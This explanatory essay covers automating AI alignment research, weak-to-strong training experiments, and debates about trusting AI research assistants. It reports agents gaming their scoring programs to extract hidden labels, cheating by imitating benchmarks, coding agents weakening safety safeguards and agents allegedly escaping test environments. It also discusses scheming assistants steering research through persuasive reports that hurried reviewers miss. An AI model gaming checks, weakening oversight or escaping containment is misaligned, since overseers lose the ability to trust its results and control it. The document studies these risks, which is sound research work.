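In the earlier of its two studies from 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong training, with the weaker model standing in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The difficulty is that the stronger model may learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced a measure of success called the performance gap recovered:

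PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student is only as accurate as the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it is as accurate as it would be with correct labels.

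The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time in total, which cost about $18,000. If the teacher's accuracy were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80 per cent, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent.

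The effort was unequal, and the human researchers were tuning known methods instead of inventing new ones. Still, the agents solved most of an open problem on this data set, and the researchers had expected some of the agents' successful ideas to fail.

The agents also found ways to cheat. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send their predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. An agent could change its answer to one question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Some agents used this method to get the labels for the five predictions they were least sure of. Others trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever one happened to score best, and used it to train the next.

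On two further tasks, the agents found ways to avoid solving the intended problem. When judging solutions to mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. When judging programs, they wrote tests and ran the programs, which gave them the labels without the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

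Some of these tricks might be sensible in another setting, since running a program is a good way to find out whether it works. They defeat the purpose here because the weak-to-strong problem is a model of cases where no such test exists. The agents were optimizing the score, which had been a good measure of progress only while nobody optimized it this hard.

### Transfer to other data and larger models

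Because agents can exploit a particular check, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on tasks the agents had not designed them for. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Both methods worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on programming. The other relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for programs.

They also tried a third method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they failed to get good enough signals out of the larger model, and they had tried only one way to get them. They conclude that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the data and models they are working with.

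Testing on unfamiliar data didn't always reveal the shortcuts. The mathematics and programming tasks each had a second set of questions of a different kind or difficulty, and methods that used the shortcuts did well on those too. For example, the most common answer to a competition problem is often correct in both sets. Testers can detect a shortcut this way only if it fails on the new data, just as they could discover the wrong goal in CoinRun only by moving the coin.

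A deeper limit is that calculating the PGR required the correct labels, which the researchers had and hid from the agents. When people actually supervise a system that is better than they are, nobody has those labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let people extend automated research to problems without a score. But a score on known labels can't establish whether a solution is general enough for that.

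### Research on ten known faults

In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, agents trained small models against ten faults, and the check on their results was better protected. The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't extract individual answers from the scoring program. They had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result. A monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data.

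For each fault, the agents tried to improve the results on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it closed 90 per cent of the gap on another. They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

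The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success, and 82 per cent for deception. They closed only 26 per cent for sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and 39 per cent for concealing uncertainty. The last figure is disappointing, because the main danger on a new question is an assistant that answers confidently when it doesn't know. But the benchmarks differ, so the numbers don't show that one fault is harder to fix than another.

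For most faults, Chen and colleagues kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates the winning scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors of about 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value. The later tests, including the benchmark that the agents had never seen, are therefore more informative. In audits of one, three and five turns, the methods helped for almost every combination of fault and length. They also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over, which supports the idea that variety in training makes good behaviour more general.

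The agents' win over human researchers is less certain. The 30 human ideas came from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, but for most faults they tried more than a hundred methods and learned from the results, while the people had one attempt. On three of the seven faults that people worked on, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. They see it as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure and agents searching for methods.

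A fairer comparison tested whether human guidance helps. The agents started from a human idea in thirty runs and chose their own direction in another thirty, and the two groups did about equally well. On problems with a score, the agents don't seem to need a person to choose their direction.

The researchers excluded the 39 or so runs, 2.4 per cent of the total, in which their monitoring had caught cheating. Some of those agents had built training data that imitated the benchmarks. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and could have missed the same things. Even a low rate matters when a laboratory keeps only the best result. At 2.4 per cent, about four of the 160 or so attempts at each fault would involve cheating. If cheating raises scores, each of those four is much more likely than an average attempt to produce the best result. The audits and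 the benchmark that the agents never saw protect against this, since a method that only games the benchmarks its agent could see should do badly on both.

In the same study, two teams of 12 agents spent a week on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten faults together. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it brought the model's scores on the ten faults close to those of the released version. These agents worked directly on the target model, whereas Wen, Qiu and colleagues had carried a method over from a small model to a large one. If a laboratory already has the larger model, doing the research on it removes the shift in model size.

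But all of these tests measure faults that researchers had already described, because people can write a benchmark only for misbehaviour they know how to recognise. Chen and colleagues chose the tests because public benchmarks existed, and because persuasive argument can get a bad result past a human judge but not past a benchmark. In the study, deception meant that a model under pressure stated something it knew to be false. A method could score well by teaching a model not to do this in the situations that the tests cover.

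The laboratory could use the same approach for its own question. It could train the stronger model under close restrictions, apply the method, and run every test of honesty it has. It would then rely on the tests instead of the assistant's prediction of whether the method will work. The tests will probably reveal the stronger model's lies if it lies in familiar ways. But if it has learned to lie in a way that no test detects, f is high for exactly the failure that the laboratory fears, and testing a hundred more methods from the assistant would only create more chances for a bad one to pass.

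## Research questions whose answers cannot be checked

If a laboratory trains a stronger model and it passes every test of honesty, somebody still has to decide whether the results show that the model is honest. Careful researchers could disagree, and no proof checker or safe experiment could settle the question before the laboratory starts to rely on the model. An AI research assistant could give an answer, but people would have no reliable way to check it.

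Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan that depends on such verdicts. Each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next one and decide whether to deploy it. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). To isolate the plan's other weaknesses, Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. If the research finds no way to align the next agent, people at least know this and can hold the agent back. It would be worse if the research failed but looked convincing.

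### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it one.

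A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across reviewers, but systematic ones do not. If nine reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. If all nine share a misconception, the majority is no more reliable than a single reviewer.

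Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium, the luminiferous aether, and polling more of them would not have exposed the error. They changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to argue that science progresses despite poor judgement because researchers test ideas, build on them and discard the failures. This process works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the decisive test may be to deploy a model and see whether it turns against its users. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to get some judgements right the first time.

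Two of these judgements matter most for a safety assessment. One is how well a measurable result, such as a score on an honesty test, predicts how the model will behave when it matters. The other is how to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Work that seems easy to check also requires smaller judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the scenarios and interpret borderline cases. A program can check that the agent's code runs, but not whether the agent made those choices well.

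### The training proxy and the true task

Developers can't safely train an assistant on these judgements by rewarding answers that people approve of, because approval doesn't indicate correctness on such tasks. They can instead train it on a related task whose answers people can check, and hope that its performance carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the related task the training proxy and the intended one the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

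An agent may need to learn what makes models lie in order to predict the results well, which is some reason for hope. But it may learn only how models behave in those tests. If the tests all miss some kind of lie, an agent could predict every result and still know nothing about that kind.

Measuring the transfer directly would require a score on the true task. Clymer and colleagues' experiments and the studies of weak-to-strong training had such a score because the researchers knew the correct answers, but nobody knows the answers to these research questions. If a judge could supply them, developers could use that judge for training and wouldn't need the proxy.

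Good performance on other fuzzy tasks doesn't show that models can handle research questions whose answers can't be checked. Some people take language models' skill at writing as a sign that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement everywhere. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing, so developers had a reliable signal to train on.

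They see two ways forward. Researchers could learn to predict how training generalises, which would remove the need for a score on the true task. Or they could improve the score with scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other, and a person judges the single point that decides the dispute. Many of these methods divide a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of the pieces remain fuzzy. A person may still have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much more capable one. Dividing the task helps only if people judge the pieces better than the whole, and nobody yet knows how far this is true of alignment research.

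### Is novelty the real problem?

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about distribution shift than Barnett and Gillen do. They say training on a proxy works only if three conditions hold: performance on the proxy must indicate performance on the true task, this link must still hold in deployment, and the performance itself must carry over to deployment. They consider the second and third conditions less worrying than the first because developers have promising techniques for coping with a shift, such as online learning, in which a model continues to train on the inputs it receives in use.

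Whether a question is new is separate from whether its answer can be checked, and this changes the argument from novelty. Nobody had found a Hadamard matrix of order 668 when Epoch AI set that problem, but a computer can check a candidate in about a second. Philosophers, by contrast, have argued about free will for more than two thousand years without agreeing on an answer. A question about free will is familiar to an assistant that has read the whole debate, but no test score could show that its answer is right. Confidence in an assistant is therefore weakest where people can't check its answers, whether the questions are new or old.

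Novelty still makes the problem worse, because a new question has no known answer to check against and experts have had little time to discover the mistakes they share. They sometimes discover these mistakes later, as physicists did with the aether.

Bowkis and colleagues may also be too optimistic about online learning for this kind of work. Failed runs will show where an assistant goes wrong when users start asking about a new programming language, but if they start asking whether more capable models are honest, its answers will go ungraded or be graded by the same fallible judges. More training could then make the assistant better at satisfying those judges. A shift may also break the link between the proxy and the true task. Skill at predicting the results of honesty tests may correlate with understanding honesty while models are too weak to fool the tests, then stop correlating once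 they are strong enough.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

People's research also contains undetected errors, so the case against relying on agents depends on whether agents' errors are harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think they are.

The most important problem is that training on human feedback removes the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent's reports contain 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. The reviewers catch 82 errors and miss 18. If training on their feedback then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, they will catch about 9 and miss about 10. The number of errors they catch has fallen by almost 90 per cent, but the number they miss has fallen by less than half.

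The research improved in that example, so pressure to satisfy reviewers isn't always harmful. It would do harm if training also taught the agent to write so persuasively that more errors became subtle. Bowkis and colleagues think agent research could contain more errors after review than comparable human research, but this is a prediction, and they acknowledge that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch.

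Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name the file for a test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which tells the model that it is being tested for scheming. A reviewer who looks would easily see that, but models can pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, and a reviewer may not think to check for those. Agents also produce far more work than people do, so reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

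People now usually invent the measures used in research, such as performance gap recovered, and agents try to improve the scores. If agents come to design the measures too, a flaw in one will affect every later study that relies on it, which can spread an error through a whole field.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

People can also reach a wrong conclusion from individually sound papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains a model's behaviour by the character training has drawn out of it. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong too.

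Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a reviewer starts by giving scheming a 50 per cent chance. Each paper reports one test, which a non-scheming agent always passes. If the shared assumption is true, a scheming agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If the assumption is false, the tests can't detect scheming, so a scheming agent always passes. The papers all correctly put the chance that the assumption is false at 20 per cent. A scheming agent's chance of passing any one test is therefore

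0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

The next agent passes all ten tests. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent calculates that a scheming agent would pass all ten with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.006. Starting from even odds, the reviewer concludes that the chance that this agent is scheming is 0.6 per cent.

But the assumption is either true for all ten papers or false for all ten, so the 20 per cent should enter the calculation only once:

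0.8 × 0.5^10 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201.

The chance of scheming is then 0.201/(1 + 0.201), or about 17 per cent, 28 times the reviewer's figure. If somebody later discovers that the assumption is false, the ten papers provide no evidence about scheming, and the chance returns to 50 per cent.

An eleventh paper with the same assumption would leave the 17 per cent almost unchanged, while an equally sensitive test that didn't depend on the assumption would lower it to about 9 per cent. Using a different method therefore helps more than adding another paper, but agents that share weights, training data and a reward model may find it hard to produce different methods. Their human reviewers also share biases.

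Reviewers can allow for a shared assumption if they know about it, and engineers already do this by drawing networks of dependencies when they argue that a system is safe. But some dependencies are hard to find. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are unrelated, but together they determine the third, so a reviewer who compares evidence two pieces at a time would miss the connection. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at once. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent picks them, people have to trust its choice.

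### "Garbage in, garbage out"

In February 2025, Clymer proposed that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents, which would do the remaining work of making more powerful systems safe. Yudkowsky asked how this plan avoided "garbage in, garbage out". If people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, how could they justifiably trust an AI system to give them good ones?

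His example was Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. As he described it, the funder believed in 2020 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2050. Suppose it wanted an AI system that would say so if this view rested on social conformity, but could train the system only on its own writing. Suppose also that whenever it held a contest for essays criticizing its views, the judges gave the prize to an essay arguing that AI was even less dangerous than the funder thought. A system trained on those judges' ratings would learn to write reassuring essays.

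One participant objected that the forecast had been less definite, with about a 15 per cent chance of AGI before 2036. The argument doesn't depend on the date, though, because it applies to any judges with a shared bias. Yudkowsky accepted that developers can train a system to solve problems whose solutions they can verify, but thought that his own institute, MIRI, would also need some clever trick to get good alignment ideas from training instead of ideas that exploit the flaws in its judgement.

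Clymer first answered with a chain of simulated researchers, each building a slightly more capable successor. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that many long tasks can't be divided among workers with less time, and that safe parts don't generally make a safe whole. Clymer then said the chain was only an illustration, and that early agents would probably get most of their skill from tasks with verifiable answers. Wentworth summarised this as training AI on easy-to-verify tasks and hoping it also does well at judging whether the next generation of AI is safe, which nobody can verify. In the terms Bowkis and colleagues later used, he was asking why anyone should expect performance on the proxy to predict performance on the true task.

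Clymer accepted most of the summary but added a last stage of training on hard-to-verify tasks. In this stage, agents would learn to imitate how people improve their opinions over time, and developers wouldn't reward them for repeating their trainers' opinions. Developers would check whether an agent changes its mind in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. After enough work, such an agent could reach conclusions that its trainers don't yet hold.

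This answers the essay contest example well, because judges can be wrong about a conclusion and still recognise sound reasoning about other subjects. But a bias about conclusions can also affect which reasoning looks sound to them. Judges who think AI is harmless may find it reasonable to dismiss evidence of danger. Developers could reduce this problem by training agents on old disputes that later evidence settled, such as the one over the aether, and rewarding them for changing their minds when the evidence at the time justified it. The plan would then depend on good reasoning habits carrying over from settled disputes to open ones. Researchers can partly test this by training agents on some fields and evaluating them on others.

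Clymer's plan also requires that the agents aren't faking good behaviour, which Clymer regards as the main problem for people to solve. Yudkowsky doubted that the chain could get even that far, because he thought a system able to simulate him successfully would already be dangerous.

### Kinds of alignment work

Much alignment research can be checked. In an essay on automating this research, Carlsmith sorts the work into three kinds by how people can evaluate the results. The examples in the table apply his categories to the laboratory's problem.

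| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" work | By a score | Raising a small model's score on an honesty benchmark |
| Normal science | By experiments and formal methods, which people interpret | Testing whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Judging whether honesty tests would catch a model that can hide its lies |

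Carlsmith's categories depend on how the results can be checked, not on how much original thinking the work takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

He is fairly optimistic about alignment research that resembles normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating that kind of work. He hopes that agents can do a lot of it and that the results will make conceptual research easier to evaluate. For example, agents could run experiments on methods of oversight, study how training generalises and look for signs of scheming. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation problems that delay the automation of other sciences. But their solutions may arrive too late for alignment, and mistakes in other fields may matter less.

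Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. One can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by examining the book itself or by looking at who wrote it and how. People rely heavily on process when they read a colleague's work, because they often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research and not just to please a reviewer. They have less such evidence about AI agents, so they have to rely more on the output. When the output is also hard to judge, readers may learn of possible problems only if the assistant is honest about its doubts.

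Wentworth thinks the boundary between normal science and conceptual work is less clear. He looked up how long cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. He believes one figure rests on an unstated assumption, apparently that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it has cleared from the gap between cells. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures without revealing the mistake, because somebody first has to ask whether the experiment measures what it seems to. Carlsmith agreed that this takes conceptual thought, but replied that once somebody has had the idea, an experiment can probably test it.

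Wentworth then pointed out that when he asks a model whether a paper is missing an important idea, he can usually check an answer that identifies one, but he can't check an answer that nothing is missing. One example is enough to show that a gap exists, but showing that there is none means ruling out every possible gap, including those nobody has thought of. A safety assessment depends on this second kind of claim, because it has to establish that nobody has overlooked an important way the model could be dangerous.

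Carlsmith replied that, if models aren't scheming, the same difficulty arises elsewhere. A company that asks a model for a better neural network design can check the suggestions but can't tell what better design the model failed to suggest. Wentworth roughly agreed. But missing a better design loses the company some efficiency, whereas a laboratory that overlooks a way for its model to deceive people may deploy a dangerous model.

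### What relying on agents would require

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers the most ambitious use of research assistants. He uses "defer" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he mostly sets scheming aside to see what else is necessary.

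The systems would need the skill to anticipate safety problems, make progress on confused philosophical questions, and judge evidence well where feedback is poor or absent. They would also have to apply these abilities faithfully on long projects that nobody can check, and continue to accept correction from people. Greenblatt's rough target is a group of systems as capable as top human experts and as trustworthy as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. They needn't be perfect, because they would work on improving their own alignment and judgement and those of their successors. He thinks well-prepared systems would then have perhaps more than a 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over other developers. That estimate assumes a good start, and he says nobody really knows how good the start has to be.

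Experts on AI safety disagree strongly, which might suggest that no training could produce reliable judgement in this field. Greenblatt mostly rejects this objection. He thinks many thoughtful researchers' judgement would be good enough despite their disagreements, and that somewhat worse judgement might make the work about five times slower without ruining it. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried because a single overconfident assessment could lead to the deployment of a misaligned system. Much of their disagreement with Greenblatt is about whether the agents' mistakes would mainly waste time or would lead to irreversible decisions.

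Checking research is difficult mainly because in some fields it takes about as long as doing the research. If agents work 50 times as fast as people, they will do about twelve and a half years of human work in three unsupervised months. Greenblatt suggests a trial a fifth as long, which would take 18 days and produce two and a half years' worth of research. People might then need many months, or even years, to decide whether it was any good. For conceptual work, he adds, even much more effort may not produce a highly accurate verdict.

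### What a rubric can score

Examiners can still measure parts of an answer when they don't know the right conclusion. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions from frontier AI research, scores each answer against a rubric, a list of points experts expect a good answer to cover. It also checks whether an answer's citations support its claims.

A rubric for the laboratory's question might give points for noticing that a more capable model could hide its lies, describing the results on small models correctly, and proposing a further experiment. These are useful to measure, because an assistant that ignores the relevant evidence or invents a source is a poor guide whatever it concludes. But two assistants could earn every point and reach opposite conclusions about whether the method will work. Because the rubric measures the quality of the discussion, the laboratory couldn't use the scores to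 tell which conclusion is true.

A rubric also reflects what its writers believe a good answer looks like. Experts who believed that 3SUM had no fast algorithm might have taken points off an answer for predicting one. If developers use the rubric in training, the assistant will learn to cover the expected points, including any that are mistaken. So a high score is best treated as evidence of competence at the parts of research that experts already understand.

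### Tests with experts and non-experts

Researchers can study uncheckable questions by using questions that only some people can check. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that only experts can judge easily. Non-experts supervise the assistant, as people would have to do on a question nobody could check, and experts then assess how well the supervision worked. Christiano's proposed test with French has the same structure.

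Greenblatt also suggests varying the quality of the supervision. Suppose a laboratory trains three copies of a model to assess medical studies. Members of the public mark the first copy's answers, medical students the second's and junior doctors the third's. Senior specialists then grade all three. If they approve 75, 77 and 78 per cent of the answers, the choice of supervisor hardly affects the results, which is some reason to hope that the model could also do well on questions too hard for the specialists. If they approve 40, 58 and 76 per cent, the copies are probably learning their supervisors' mistakes and would learn the specialists' mistakes too if the specialists supervised them.

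Even with the encouraging result, the model could have reached the specialists' standard by imitating their writing in its initial training data, and no such writing exists for questions that nobody understands. Christiano saw the same weakness in his own test.

Another proposal applies to Wentworth's problem with "nothing is missing". One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team uses other agents to help find them. If the second team finds 90 of 100 hidden errors, the laboratory learns how often its review process misses such errors. It learns much less about errors that the first team and its agent couldn't imagine. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on forecasts of related events, to see whether they account for the connections that mislead the reviewer of the ten papers.

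Some judgements that were hard to check when researchers made them can be checked against held-out results. Greenblatt also suggests having an assistant try to reproduce or improve on unpublished conceptual work from two research groups, MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk. This would test an unusually relevant kind of research, with little risk that the work had leaked into the assistant's training data. But even if the assistant reached the same conclusions as MIRI, those conclusions might be wrong.

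The most realistic of these tests uses the records of finished projects. Researchers would give an agent a project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point, ask it to continue, and compare its work with what people did next. The test could include moments when somebody had to decide whether to believe a surprising result or abandon a favourite idea. Most benchmarks leave these decisions out. The examiner knows which decisions turned out well if the project ended in a clear result. But if its conclusion is still in dispute, the examiner knows only what people decided, and can't mark the agent down for deciding differently.

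## Gradual deployment and the record of research assistants in use

A laboratory can start its assistant on tasks close to the test questions, move on to slightly less familiar ones when those go well, and correct the assistant after each move. Questions such as whether a stronger model will be honest can come later. If every step is small, the assistant never has to cross a large distribution shift at once. But small steps can add up to a large error, and correction depends on people noticing failures while they can still undo them.

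### A chain of small steps

Clymer's chain of simulated researchers is an explicit version of this idea. It starts with an AI system that does what a particular expert would do in three months. Developers test the system on work of that length and check that it isn't faking good behaviour. The system then helps to build and test one that can do six months' work, which does the same for a twelve-month system, and so on. Ten doublings take the chain from three months to 256 years.

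A three-month system has to judge a successor that can do more than it can, so Clymer proposes using many copies of the older system. Together they could produce something like six months' work for the successor to learn from, and Clymer bets that ten copies could tell whether the successor was as competent as it should be. Because each change is small, Clymer sees little reason for a successor to do well in its tests and then behave very differently, unless it had been pretending. People could therefore concentrate on detecting pretence in the first systems.

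Wentworth's objection to dividing up long tasks comes partly from computer science. Some computations take many steps in sequence, and extra workers can't shorten them much unless the number of workers grows exponentially. Research is often sequential too. A mathematician may need to finish one lemma to find out what the next should be, and Barnett and Gillen expect discoveries in a large project to change its course. The copies could work one after another instead, but each would have to rely on what its predecessor passed on, and much of the predecessor's understanding can get lost. Wentworth adds that Ought, a research organisation, tried roughly this experiment years ago and it did not work at all. Clymer then defended the chain only as an illustration of how trust could pass from one system to the next.

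Besides length, tasks differ in the skills they require. One commenter imagined putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. The musician might do great damage without ever having faked kindness, because running an economy takes skills the musician was never tested on. Similarly, a twelve-month project may be the first in which an assistant has to decide that a whole line of research has failed. Clymer replied that developers would test for the necessary skills separately, and could instruct agents not to do anything people would obviously object to.

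A small step in capability could still be the one that matters for the laboratory's question, because a model that can hide its lies from every honesty test may be only slightly more capable than one that can't.

### How errors add up

Suppose each system in the chain preserves 99 per cent of what its predecessor got right, and nobody recovers the rest. The share left after n steps is 0.99^n, which is about 90 per cent after 10 steps and 61 per cent after 50.

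Making the steps smaller doesn't necessarily help. Ten doublings cover about the same distance as 50 steps of 15 per cent each. To keep 90 per cent intact after those 50 steps, each step would have to preserve 99.8 per cent. Smaller steps are worth taking only if the error per step falls faster than the number of steps rises.

Correcting inherited errors makes a bigger difference. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a slight push but leaves the bowl after a hard one. Suppose each system in a chain adds 1 percentage point of error but repairs half of the error it inherits. The total goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 points and never reaches 2, however long the chain. Without repair, the total would reach 50 points after 50 systems.

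But a system can repair only the errors it recognises. If its standard of good evidence has slipped, it will judge its successor by the lower standard. Clymer suggests running a varied population of systems that are likely to go wrong in different ways and can notice each other's mistakes. Copies of a single model would be bad at this because they would probably make the same mistakes. Clymer doesn't know whether the bowl is a good analogy, and argues only that sufficiently skilled agents would keep errors down as well as people would, which could be true even if people would do it badly.

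### Online learning and low stakes

Developers can also correct an assistant using results from its actual work. In online learning, the assistant answers questions as they arrive, people or programs grade some of the answers, and developers train it on those grades before the next batch of questions. The training data then change with the questions, so a distribution shift raises errors temporarily instead of permanently.

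Suppose an assistant starts receiving 1,000 questions a day of a new kind and at first gets half of them wrong. If each day's training halves its error rate, it makes 500 errors on the first day, 250 on the second, and about 1,000 altogether. Over 100 days, it gets 1 per cent of the new questions wrong, although no test before deployment included any of them.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 1,000 errors do. In 2021, Christiano defined a situation as low stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If each error wastes an hour, the laboratory loses 1,000 hours and gains an assistant that can do a new kind of work. If one of the 500 errors on the first day does lasting harm, the later improvement will not undo it.

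Much research meets this condition. When an assistant writes a faulty analysis script, proposes a hopeless experiment or submits a proof that Lean rejects, somebody throws the work away and tries again. Other uses meet it only if a person checks the work before anyone builds on it. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a literature review. The researcher has to check whether the assistant overlooked conflicting evidence or made claims that the cited papers don't support. A missed contradiction does little harm at first, but could do a lot once a dozen later studies assume it isn't there.

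Approving a successor model does not meet the condition. If the successor is deceptive, one wrong approval could let it do irreversible harm, including to the training of the next model. Publishing instructions for making a dangerous pathogen also fails the condition, because nobody can take them back.

A task's risk can depend on where it is done. Writing code is usually low-stakes, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident report about two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Errors in such safeguards are more serious because the safeguards exist to reveal other errors. Even a trial is low-stakes only if it stays contained. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

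Online learning also needs grades that are right on average, so it still has the garbage-in problem that Yudkowsky raised with Clymer. Online learning is therefore unsuitable for teaching an assistant to judge whether a successor is honest, because people can't grade those judgements reliably and mistakes are unacceptable.

### The four-hour assistant

Barnett and Gillen apply similar reasoning to an assistant that seems safe because it never works for long. It does the equivalent of four hours of human work almost instantly, reports to a researcher and waits for the next task. They ask what would happen if it sped up alignment research thirtyfold, so that a year of the field's work took less than two weeks.

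A researcher who works 12 hours a day would then have to direct 30 × 12 = 360 hours of work, or 90 four-hour tasks. That leaves eight minutes per task to understand the report, judge it and decide what the assistant should do next. Barnett and Gillen think an assistant with bad aims could easily give convincing explanations under these conditions and gradually steer the research.

They also see a problem with memory. If developers wipe the assistant's memory after every task, it will spend each four-hour period catching up, as a newcomer to the Manhattan Project would have done. If they let it remember, it can plan from one task to the next, and the four-hour limit does little to constrain it. Some work also makes sense only as a whole. A researcher who sees the first four hours of a twelve-hour proof may be unable to tell whether the assistant is making progress.

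The eight minutes come almost entirely from the thirtyfold speed-up. If the speed-up is S, the researcher has 60/S minutes for each hour of the assistant's work, however long the tasks or the working day. At a speed-up of 30, that is two minutes, or eight for a four-hour task. At a speed-up of 3, it is 20 minutes, or 80 for a four-hour task, enough for a serious review. A laboratory can therefore oversee the assistant better by accepting slower research, if competition allows.

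It can also divide the time unevenly. A researcher could spend 80 minutes on each of nine randomly chosen reports and none on the other 81. This would give a fair idea of the average quality, which is what matters when the stakes are low. But it would miss a single disastrous report nine times in ten.

The choice between wiping the memory and keeping it looks less stark than it did in early 2024. A memory file like the one Chen and colleagues' agents kept is a compromise, because a language model can read it much faster than a new scientist could learn a project. But any time people spend checking the file counts toward the same eight minutes.

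The assumption furthest from current practice is that the assistant can be relied on to finish a four-hour task.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

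These figures rule out a speed-up close to thirtyfold if people have to do the failed tasks themselves. If a person had to redo every failed two-to-four-hour task from scratch, and the successful ones took no time, the work would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. The real limit is higher because a failed attempt often leaves something useful, but whoever takes over also has to find out what went wrong.

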